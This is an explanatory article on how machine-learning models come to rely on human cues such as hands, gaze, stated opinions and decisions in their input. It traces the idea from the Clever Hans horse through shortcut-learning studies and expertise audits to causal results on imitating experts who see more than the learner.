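# Human actions in the input as shortcuts for inferring human intent

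## Human actions as part of what a model sees

Machine-learning models that learn from people usually receive input that contains traces of human behavior. A video of a kitchen shows hands, and a question to a chatbot often includes the asker's own guess at the answer. A human cue is any of these traces, such as a hand, a glance, an order, a mark, or a stated opinion. Because these cues carry information about what people know and want, a model can come to rely on them and learn little else about its task. Psychologists documented a case of this kind in a horse long before such models existed.

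Clever Hans was a horse who became famous in Berlin in 1904 because he seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot, moved his head for yes and no, and walked over to objects that a questioner named. Fraud seemed unlikely because he also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, signed a statement that they had found no tricks, but they did not explain how Hans did it.

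The psychologist Carl Stumpf began a closer investigation that October, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English translation of Pfungst's 1907 book, describes them. Pfungst gave Hans the same kinds of problem with a questioner who knew the answer and with nobody present who knew it. He alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame failures on a tired or moody horse. When the questioner knew the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98 percent of 42 trials. When only Hans could see the card, he was right in 8 percent of 49. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated them knowing the answers.

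So something passed from the questioner to the horse, and Pfungst looked for the sense that picked it up. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand out of sight or step into view. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of the 35 in which he certainly could not. (In another 11 trials Pfungst could not tell, because Hans strained so hard to get a look.)

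Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved at most a fifth of a millimeter. Some people suggested that the head moved because the horse had stopped. Stopwatch measurements mostly supported Pfungst, but he got stronger evidence by controlling the movement himself. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. About 25 more trials like this came out the same way. Setting a variable to learn what it causes, instead of only observing it, is called an intervention.

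*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such failures in machine learning, attributes the horse's success to facial expressions. Pfungst's evidence points to movement of the whole head, since a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get the right number. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two of them made a small movement similar to von Osten's, without knowing what Pfungst was watching for.

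Hans answered by reading a human action. Von Osten rewarded correct taps, and Hans could produce them by watching von Osten, so he could not learn from the carrots that his teacher meant to teach him arithmetic.

### A robot that must choose between two objects

One of Pfungst's lesser-known tests resembles a problem in robotics. Von Osten laid colored cloths in a row and asked Hans to fetch one by its color. As he asked, he turned his head and body toward the cloth he wanted, and the horse walked in that direction. In 103 trials, Hans succeeded 37 percent of the time from posture alone, and 54 percent when successes that needed von Osten's corrective calls are included. Of 63 wrong choices, 73 percent were the cloth next to the right one, as would be expected if Hans misread the direction rather than confused the colors.

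Suppose a robot in a kitchen has to hand a person either a mug or a glass from the counter, depending on which one the person wants. Its designers train it on video clips of people in kitchens, hoping it will learn to use the surroundings. For example, a steaming kettle suggests the mug, and a carton of juice suggests the glass. In nearly every clip, though, the person is already reaching for the object they want.

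The label is the answer a model learns to produce for a given input, here "mug" or "glass". If the designers label each clip with the object the person picked up, the label and the hand in the clip come from the same act.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training data without using the information the designers intended. For the robot, it might be "choose whatever is nearest the hand". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape always appeared in the same two corners, and the network learned to tell them apart by position.

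Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The star-and-moon network did well on new pictures with the old arrangement but performed no better than chance when the shapes changed places. This kind of shift also occurs for the robot when someone wants it to act before they reach, or when they reach across the glass to get the mug.

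Testing on more clips of the same kind would not expose the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on familiar data, so only data that differ in some systematic way can distinguish them. They add that the training examples do not indicate which of the two rules the network's makers intended.

The remaining terms describe ways to learn from what people do. A demonstration is a record of a person or an expert program doing a task that designers use to train a learner. For example, someone might steer the robot's arm by remote control to fetch mugs and glasses while the robot stores the camera images and the commands.

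Behavioral cloning trains a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, to predict a demonstrator's actions from the demonstrator's observations. A robot trained this way produces the movement that usually followed similar images in the demonstrations, so it needs no representation of what, for example, a mug is for.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward from behavior. If a person walks past a clean glass to take a mug from a far cupboard, they presumably wanted the mug enough to walk farther for it. Reward here means how good a state is in itself, whereas value also counts the good things the state leads to. A full kettle has little reward, but it has value because it leads to tea.

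A reward model learns from people's choices to score how good an outcome or an answer is. People might watch two recordings of the robot at work and pick the better one, and the designers would then train the robot to earn high scores from the reward model. The scores can reflect anything that influenced people's choices, whether good judgment or a flattering camera angle.

Confounders complicate all of these methods. A confounder is a factor that influences both a cue or action and the outcome. For example, a cold morning may lead a person to put on a sweater and to want tea, so sweaters and mugs appear together in the clips although neither causes the other.

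### How the cue gets in

Human cues enter a model's input in four ways, and the kitchen has room for each of them.

A demonstrator's last action can leave a trace in what the model sees next. When an operator steers a robot arm toward a mug, each new picture shows the arm already heading there because of the previous command. Operators seldom change course abruptly, so a model trained to imitate them can predict the next command fairly well by repeating the last one. This is known as the copycat problem.

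The input may also show another person's behavior, such as the hand over the counter, the direction of a person's eyes, or the tilt of von Osten's head. This person doesn't have to be demonstrating anything to the learner, or even know that a learner is present.

Decisions also leave records, such as a note on the cupboard door, a mug set out the night before, or a clinician's order for a test. By the time a model receives the record, the person is no longer there, and the data may not include what they saw or knew when they decided.

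Finally, people make choices and state opinions, often to the model directly. A person tells the robot "I think the glass is clean", or prefers one of two answers from a chatbot. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) studies how little authority such an opinion needs to influence small language models on multiple-choice questions. The prompts included a hint toward one of the answers, which the user credited to a professor, a friend or a dog. One model wrote in its reasoning, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." The example is comic and the models are small, but the cue is ordinary, since users often put their own guesses into questions, and some of those guesses are right.

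### Fact, belief and wish

When a person reaches for a mug, the action may reveal a fact about the mug, such as that it is clean, since people tend to leave a mug alone if they can see that it is dirty. It may instead reveal only the person's belief that the mug is clean, or a wish, such as for something hot to drink. Usually the mug is clean, the person believes it is, and the person wants a drink, so a model trained on such cases doesn't need to distinguish the three.

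When a person reaches for a mug, a robot can infer that the mug is sound or that the person wants tea. These inferences can lead to different actions when the person is wrong about the mug. Suppose it has a crack on the side that faces the robot and not the person. If the robot takes the reach as evidence that the mug is sound, it hands over a leaking mug. If it instead infers from the same input that the person wants tea, and uses its own camera to judge the mug, it can fetch a better one.

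Hans tapped out the answer his questioner believed was correct. Most questioners knew the right answer, so the horse looked clever. But newspapers reported that Hans once gave the wrong day of the week. When a bystander objected, von Osten agreed that it was Friday, not Thursday, and asked again, and Hans answered Friday. Pfungst found records of only seven cases in which Hans seemed to know better than the questioner. He attributed four of them, with varying confidence, to the questioner's poor concentration, which could shift the questioner's head movement by a tap or two and accidentally produce the right answer.

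A stated opinion can even differ from the speaker's own belief. Von Osten liked to test Hans by suggesting that two times two made five, and Hans tapped four. Admirers took this for independent thought. Pfungst tried the test himself and found that, whatever he said, the horse tapped four when he was thinking of "two times two" and five when he was thinking of "five". A language model is in the opposite position, because it typically has the speaker's words but no access to the speaker's thoughts.

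The same confusion of fact and belief matters in work with sniffer dogs. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* notes that dogs will often follow a human cue even when it conflicts with what they perceive, and that a handler's expectation about whether a scent is present can change the team's accuracy. Handlers who know where a target is may linger there without meaning to, which makes the dog look accurate in a test. In a real search the handler only suspects where the target is, so a dog that follows the handler's cues adds no information to that suspicion.

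In the cloth test, by contrast, von Osten's posture showed which cloth he wanted. The result was worthless as proof that Hans knew his colors, but if the task had been to bring von Osten the cloth he wanted, following his posture would have been a sensible, if imprecise, way to do it. Whether using a human cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the learner was supposed to learn. The kitchen robot's designers, for example, might reasonably want it to notice a hand.

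### "Clever Hans" without the people

In animal research, the term "Clever Hans effect" has kept its original meaning. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* uses it for animals that respond to unintentional cues from the people testing them instead of solving the problem. Researchers still guard against the effect. For *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance*, an experienced trainer watched the other experimenters' posture and gaze during tests of the first six of the sixteen horses.

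Machine-learning researchers widened the term to cover any case where a model gets the right answer from a cue unrelated to the task, whether or not the cue involves human behavior. A popular example is the story of a tank detector that learned to recognize snow or trees in its photographs instead of tanks. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cautions that the historical evidence for this story is weak, though there are confirmed examples of the problem.

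*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one confirmed shortcut, in an image classifier that scored well on a standard photo collection. The researchers computed which parts of each picture had contributed to the classifier's decision. For some horse pictures, it was the lower left corner, which held a text tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The researchers then intervened, much as Pfungst had. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the "horse" classification, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected a deep neural network with similarly high accuracy, a difference that the two models' test scores had not shown.

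The classifier in that example was trained with labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found the same fault in models that learn without task labels, by working out which inputs resemble one another. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of one such model, built for medical images. The classifier reached 88.6 percent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But in the more varied of its two sources of X-rays, it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the cases without COVID-19, and the underlying model was matching images partly by the text printed on them. The paper presents its finding as a first for unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported the effect in one part of that field, models that learn to spot unusual inputs.

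The unsupervised case is more serious because developers build many other systems on top of such models, and each can inherit the flaw. Kauffmann and colleagues examined how three general-purpose image models compared photographs of fish and found that all three responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish. For two of the models, the researchers then kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer helped distinguish one kind of fish from another. Accuracy fell from 82.2 to 78.6 percent in one model and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent in the other.

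## When a person's action is good evidence of what they want

A reach toward a mug helps the kitchen robot only if it adds to what the robot can work out from the rest of the scene. If everyone with a steaming kettle wanted the mug, a robot that had noticed the kettle would gain nothing from the hand. What matters is how much an observer's uncertainty about the person's goal shrinks on seeing the action, when the observer already knows the other features of the scene. Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information:

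I(goal; action | features) = H(goal | features) − H(goal | features, action)

Here H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". An observer who thinks a person is equally likely to want either of two objects has one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose people want the mug and the glass equally often, and their hand goes to the one they want 95 percent of the time. Suppose the other features, such as the kettle and the juice carton, identify the wanted object 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of the hand's. The features alone leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which object the person wants. Seeing the hand as well reduces that to 0.23 bits, so the hand adds 0.49 bits of information. For an observer who can already see the hand, the kettle and the carton add only 0.06 bits.

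A signal can add bits of information without leading to better choices. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) values a signal by how much it would raise the payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how the signal relates to the outcome and always chooses the best option. If the robot earns a point for each right object, seeing the hand raises its best possible score from 80 to 95 percent. Adding the features to the hand doesn't raise the score further. When the hand and the features indicate different objects, the hand indicates the right one 83 percent of the time, so the ideal robot always follows the hand, and the kettle affects only how confident the robot is.

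The value of a cue is an upper limit on what a learner can get from it, and real decision-makers often get less. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which defines the value of information in a similar way, notes that people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight. Guo and colleagues measured the shortfall in data from an experiment on spotting deepfake videos. An AI model's predictions carried about 65 percent of the value of all the information in their analysis, and people's own judgments carried about 15 percent. People who could consult the predictions reached only about 30 percent.

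A learner also needs the information in a form it can use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, although hardly anyone could name the topic from it. They instead measure how much a particular family of models can extract, by training one model on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the signal, then subtracting the first score from the second. They devised the method to study the inner layers of language models, but the robot's designers could use it by training one model on clips with the hand masked out and another on the full clips.

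### When the hand is missing or the motive changes

A hand is visible in nearly all of the training clips. Suppose that in use it is absent in 60 percent of cases, because people want the robot to act before they reach. A robot that follows the hand when it is visible and otherwise guesses is right in 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 68 percent of cases. A robot that ignores hands and uses the other features is right in 80 percent. A robot that follows the hand when it is visible and otherwise uses the other features is right in 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 86 percent.

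| Rule | Hand always visible | Hand absent in 60% of cases | Hand absent in 60%, and people reach to clear things away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the hand, otherwise guess | 95% | 68% | 32% |
| Use the other features only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the hand, otherwise use the features | 95% | 86% | 50% |

If a hand is present in a share p of cases, following it in those cases and guessing in the rest gives an accuracy of 0.95p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 80 percent only when p is more than two thirds. The combined rule beats the features alone however rarely hands appear, as long as following a hand gives the right answer more than 80 percent of the time.

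This condition no longer holds if people start reaching for things to clear them away. Someone who wants the mug may first move the glass, and following the hand may then be right only 5 percent of the time. The hand still carries 0.49 bits of information, because a robot programmed to expect clearing up could choose the other object. But a robot that learned its rule from the old clips can't detect this change, and the combined rule's accuracy drops to 50 percent.

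When people reach for different reasons, the reach itself carries less information about their goal. If half of all reaches are for taking and half for clearing, and nothing in the scene distinguishes them, an observer can learn nothing about the goal from the hand. Even if only slightly more than one reach in six is for clearing, the robot would do better to ignore the hand and use the features.

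So a cue helps only if it is present when the model is used and the same motive still produces it. The person must also have information that the model lacks, and the model's output must not change what the person does.

### Whether people know something the data leave out

People generally know what they want to drink better than a robot does, so a person's reach for a drink can easily give the robot information about what they want. It is harder for a reach to add information about facts, such as whether a mug is clean. If the person judges the mug from the same view as the robot's camera, and the robot can read the picture equally well, the reach adds nothing.

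Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test of whether experts' decisions carry information that the recorded features lack. It first assumes they don't, so decisions and outcomes are unrelated among cases with the same features. Swapping the decisions between two such cases should then cause no more errors on average. The test pairs up these cases, swaps the decisions within each pair at random, counts the errors and repeats this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the experts were probably using information outside the recorded features.

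The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors there decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine recorded facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment for the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back to the hospital within 30 days.

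The doctors' accuracy looked poor. They were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7. The doctors were being cautious, and admitted 99 percent of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with 73 percent under the rule. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result (p < 0.001).

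Blood thinners are one possible explanation, since they can make bleeding worse and the score leaves them out. If the hospital added them to the recorded features, the doctors' decisions might contribute less. The test shows that the doctors had some extra information but doesn't measure how much, and in most pairs the swap made no difference. In some of the 42 pairs, the decision itself may have affected the outcome, because an admitted patient has more opportunity to receive urgent treatment than one at home. Alur and colleagues reduced this risk by counting readmissions, and a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment. But they acknowledge that their test does not allow for decisions that affect outcomes.

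Experts can also contribute when they see only what a model sees. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 X-rays that all eight algorithms flagged as positive, one radiologist correctly cleared 43 percent of the patients without the condition, while missing 16 percent of those with it. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so the images contained information that the algorithms had failed to extract. However, the study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the right answer, so part of the advantage may come from habits that radiologists share.

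Extra information is not always useful, either. *Man and machine* (2026), which compares judges with risk-assessment software, notes that a judge may see remorse or a gang tattoo that the software's data omit, but may also be swayed by fatigue or a defendant's demeanor. Both kinds of influence affect a model that treats the judge's decision as a cue. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection agency that deliberately gave its algorithm families' histories but no explicit information about current concerns, which only the workers had. The paper suggests that this division may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other.

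### When actions change what happens next

Much of what people do is meant to change the outcome, unlike a doctor's diagnosis, which does not alter whether a lung has collapsed. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the expertise test to such cases, using records of student advising at Georgia State University. Advisers could learn things in conversation that the university's software lacked. For example, one adviser planned a schedule with classrooms close together for a student who could not walk long distances because of a medical condition.

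The researchers tested whether each of 20 kinds of advice was linked to later grades or enrollment among students with similar records. Five kinds were, and these made up 67 percent of all advice. Three of the five were linked to lower grades. Either the advice did harm, or advisers gave it to students whose troubles did not appear in the records. The advisers' written notes supported the second explanation. A model trained only on the records might still learn that meeting with an adviser lowers a student's grades.

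Schechtman and colleagues also prove that records of features, actions and outcomes can never settle such a question by themselves, because the same data can arise whether or not the adviser targets help skillfully. For example, students who ask for help with their schedule may be more likely to enroll next term whatever the adviser says. Hidden confounders like this limit what any learner can infer from people who have information it lacks.

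The robot's own output creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the robot uses the kettle to guess that a person wants the mug, and slides the mug forward. If the person takes whatever is closest, their action reflects only the robot's guess. Because that guess came from the features, the action adds no further information about the goal, and I(goal; action | features) falls to zero. The robot's guesses would look accurate in the records because people always took the object it had chosen, and further training on those records would reinforce its guesses even when they were wrong.

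### Why training favors the cue

When a hand is visible in every training clip, two rules that will score 68 and 86 percent in use both score 95 percent on the clips. Learning about kettles therefore doesn't improve the robot's accuracy in training. Most training methods also reward well-judged confidence, so the kettle still helps, but only by the 0.06 bits of information it adds to what the hand provides.

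This explains why a model might neglect a weaker feature, but not why models also neglect features that are more reliable than the cue. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples in which one feature gave the right answer every time. A second feature, the shortcut, gave the right answer 90 percent of the time but had values ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model got every training example right, but when the researchers reversed the shortcut's relationship with the answer, accuracy fell below 40 percent, worse than guessing.

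Puli and colleagues explain that training pushes a model like this toward the smallest weights that still separate the two classes by a safe margin. Because the shortcut's values were large, a small weight on it handled most examples, and the model could memorize the noise in the remaining tenth. This took smaller weights in total than relying on the perfect feature. They reduced the problem with training objectives that encourage a similar margin on every example. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows mathematically that shortcuts can still dominate a network when the margin is controlled, so the push toward small weights cannot be the only cause.

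A more general account distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data with two features. One predicted the label 90 percent of the time. The other did so 85 percent of the time, but its signal was 64 times as strong. Neural networks relied on the stronger signal more than a statistically ideal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

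Similarly, in pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label, an image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's color was the less reliable guide. In composite photographs of birds, making the background smaller or removing its color helped networks identify birds against a misleading background. A moving hand near the center of a clip may be highly available in the same sense, though these experiments did not involve hands.

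Hermann and colleagues also derived that a simplified nonlinear network favors the more available of two equally predictive features, and proved that a linear network does not. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Puli and colleagues, in which a linear model learned a shortcut. The noise in that experiment probably explains the difference, because it let the model memorize the exceptions, and the data in Hermann and colleagues' vector experiments had nothing comparable.

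Timing matters too. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which a simplified network learns the cue before the intended feature:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the intended feature, and α is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. If the hand is right in 95 percent of clips, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the network would learn the hand first if the hand's signal were more than about 1.1 times as strong as the kettle's. This assumes the kettle is perfectly reliable. Since the kitchen features are right only 80 percent of the time, the real threshold would presumably be lower. Early in training, the network in this model does worse than chance on the examples where the cue is wrong.

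*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a related pattern in which a language model's predictions improve as soon as it learns one easy feature, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has not learned features that require deeper reasoning. The paper proposes finding the examples without easy features and training the model on more of them.

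How many such examples a model needs depends on how hard the intended feature is to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for writing positive text when a prompt had a certain target feature and negative text when it didn't. A second, irrelevant feature usually accompanied the target. The researchers varied the share of training prompts in which the irrelevant feature appeared alone. With the easiest targets, the model needed no such prompts to respond correctly to the irrelevant feature alone. With harder targets, it needed them to make up 1 or 5 percent of training prompts, and with the hardest, which involved counting spaces, 50 percent. Even then it did badly on prompts that contained both features, apparently because it had learned to respond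 as if the target were always absent.

In the kitchen, the corresponding examples are clips in which the hand goes to the object the person doesn't want. These make up 5 percent of the training data. Whether 5 percent is enough would depend on how easily the robot can recognize a steaming kettle, and earlier training can affect that. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that a language model can acquire a preference for grammatical features over superficial ones from general text before it learns a specific task, though this took a lot of data.

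## What can be proved about learning from people who know more than the learner

When a doctor or a student adviser acts on something that the records leave out, a model that sees the action can infer some of the missing information. A model that imitates the person has to choose the action itself, so it has neither that information nor a person's action to infer it from. Researchers in causal inference have proved under what conditions an imitator can still do as well as the person it copies.

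### A perfect copy of a perfect driver

Suppose engineers want to train a self-driving car on drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which human drivers also watch. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) use this example in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* to show that a learner can drive badly even if it perfectly copies a perfect driver.

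They reduce the scene to variables that are each 0 or 1. Z stands for the positions and speeds in the footage, L for the tail light, X for the driver's choice of acceleration, and Y for the reward. U is a chance influence on the light that the footage doesn't show. Z and U are independent coin flips, and three equations determine the rest:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The symbol ⊕, "exclusive or", gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match. The symbol ¬ swaps 0 and 1. This leaves four equally likely cases:

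| Z | U | L | Driver's X | Driver's Y | Clone's average Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The driver earns 1 every time. Putting the second equation into the third gives Y = Z ⊕ ¬L ⊕ Z ⊕ L. The two Zs cancel, because any value combined with itself gives 0, and ¬L ⊕ L is always 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = ¬U, so the driver's choice is unrelated to Z. In the footage, drivers choose 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1. A perfect clone reproduces those frequencies, so it chooses at random with equal probability. Its reward is Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L = X ⊕ U, which averages 0.5 because its choice is unrelated to U. Any other policy based only on Z also averages 0.5. More footage wouldn't help, because the clone already matches the recorded behavior exactly.

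These equations aren't a realistic model of driving. For example, the driver responds to the light in opposite ways when Z is 0 and when Z is 1. Zhang and colleagues chose an extreme case in which the light always matters and the footage contains no sign of it. On a real highway, the front car visibly slows soon after its light comes on, so a clone would probably react late rather than at random.

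Given Z, the driver's action still removes the one bit of uncertainty about the light, so a passenger who couldn't see the light could infer its state from what the driver did. The clone can't do this because it has replaced the driver and has nobody to watch.

### When copying can work

Whether an imitator can match an expert depends on how the variables influence one another, which a causal diagram shows with arrows from causes to their effects. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that, in every world that fits the diagram and the data, would earn each reward as often as the expert does.

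They prove that this is possible exactly when the imitator can observe a set of variables that explains every connection between the expert's action and the reward, apart from the effect of the action itself. In symbols, if S is the set and G′ is the causal diagram without the arrows that leave X, the condition is:

(Y ⊥ X | S) in G′

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". If such a set exists, the imitator can copy how often the expert takes each action given S. This is ordinary behavioral cloning with carefully chosen inputs.

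In the highway diagram, Z has arrows to L, X and Y. The tail light L has arrows to X and Y, and X has an arrow to Y. Removing the arrow from X to Y leaves a path from X back through L to Y. Knowing Z doesn't block that path, because the light still varies when Z is fixed, so the condition fails.

Now suppose the light affects what the driver does but doesn't directly affect the outcome, so the diagram has no arrow from L to Y. For example, a driver might ease off whenever a light comes on, even when the gap is so large that easing off makes no difference. The remaining paths between X and Y all pass through Z, and Z is visible in the footage, so the condition holds. The clone eases off as often as the driver but at different moments, and it earns the same reward on average.

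An imitator may also do without a cue if it can see what produced the cue. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns that a learner without a microphone can't hear. The horn depends on the traffic in front, behind and to the side: H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S. The driver's action is X = H, and the reward, ¬X ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S, is always 1. A learner with cameras on all sides can work out H from the traffic and also earn 1. Without side cameras, it earns 0.5 on average under every policy.

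Kumor and colleagues extend the condition to tasks with several actions. A later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake harmless, so an imitator may match the expert's overall result even if it can't copy every step. An earlier mistake can also make a correctly copied later action fail. In one of their examples, the expert's first action depends on a hidden fact, and the second action works only because the first compensated for that fact. The imitator sees everything it needs to copy the second action, but it has to guess the first, so it scores 0.5 instead of 1.

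A failed condition means that imitation fails in some world that fits the diagram, but the loss may be small in most of them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the diagram that failed the condition, ordinary cloning missed the expert's average reward by only 0.19 percent. In the other three, clones with badly chosen inputs missed by 0.13 to 0.27 percent, compared with about 0.05 percent for clones whose inputs met the condition. In one diagram, the clone did worse when it used everything it could see. (A dashboard brake light can also mislead an imitator, but because it comes on after the driver brakes.)

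The theorems show where an imitator could go badly wrong, but a designer needs other evidence to tell how likely that is. The designer also has to know the causal diagram, and can't tell from the footage alone that drivers were watching something the camera didn't record.

### Inferring the reward instead of copying

Inverse reinforcement learning may look like a way out, because drivers want to avoid a crash whether or not the drone can see the tail light. The usual model treats people as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose better actions more often but not always:

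P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best action. With two options, an observer can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from the person's choices. If a person reaches for the mug 95 percent of the time, that product is ln 19, or about 2.9. A careful person with a mild preference for the mug and a careless person with a strong one could behave identically.

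Hidden information distorts this inference. In the highway example, drivers choose each action half the time for any value of Z, so the two actions would appear equally good under the model. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors always give treatment A to the 25 percent of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, someone using the usual analysis may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, though every patient got the right treatment.

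Bareinboim and colleagues show that the problem doesn't depend on the noisy-rationality model. In their version of inverse reinforcement learning, the learner can see Y, which now stands for the distance to the front car, and knows that the reward is α × Y for some positive α. It looks for a policy that does at least as well as the driver for every positive α.

Inverse reinforcement learning works well when there is no hidden confounder. Suppose that action 1 always gives Y = 1 and action 0 always gives Y = 0, and that the driver means to take action 1 but slips at random and takes action 0 10 percent of the time. The driver earns 0.9α on average, and so does a clone, which copies the slips. The inverse reinforcement learner infers from the data that action 1 is better, so it always takes it and earns α.

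In the second case, the front car slows down half the time (U = 1). The driver sees the tail light and chooses X = ¬U, and Y = X ⊕ U. The driver therefore always gets Y = 1, whether X was 0 or 1. A learner that estimates the reward of a new policy π from these records calculates:

α × [π(0) × 1 + π(1) × 1] = α

Here π(0) and π(1) are the probabilities that the policy chooses each action. They add up to 1, so every policy appears to be as good as the driver's. The learner might choose action 1 every time, which would really earn 0.5α. The driver's skill is part of the problem, because the recording contains no examples of anyone accelerating toward a car that is slowing down.

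Bareinboim and colleagues offer a method that works in some other cases. The learner first finds a minimal set of inputs that satisfies the imitation condition, then considers only policies that use those inputs. The recorded data are enough to calculate how such policies would perform. In a simulation with hidden confounders, this method outperformed the expert by using some prior knowledge about the reward, while standard cloning and standard inverse reinforcement learning did worse than the expert. The method doesn't work for the tail light because no set of inputs in the drone footage satisfies the condition.

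### Working around the missing information

A recording may contain enough history to compensate for part of what it leaves out. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses airline ticket prices as an example. The staff who set profit margins know about seasons and events that the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final prices, but neither the dataset nor the staff setting the margins have this information.

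Of the two kinds of missing information, an imitator should try to infer the season, because the staff used it, but ignore the cost fluctuations, which were never part of their reasoning. Ignoring the fluctuations is difficult because they affect both the prices and the market conditions in the dataset, so a clone may mistake those conditions for the reason behind a price.

Economists deal with this kind of problem by using an instrument, a variable that helps predict the input of interest, is unrelated to the hidden noise, and affects the outcome only through that input. Shao and colleagues use older parts of the same recording as the instrument. If the current cost fluctuation is unrelated to those k steps earlier, records from before that point can't contain any trace of it.

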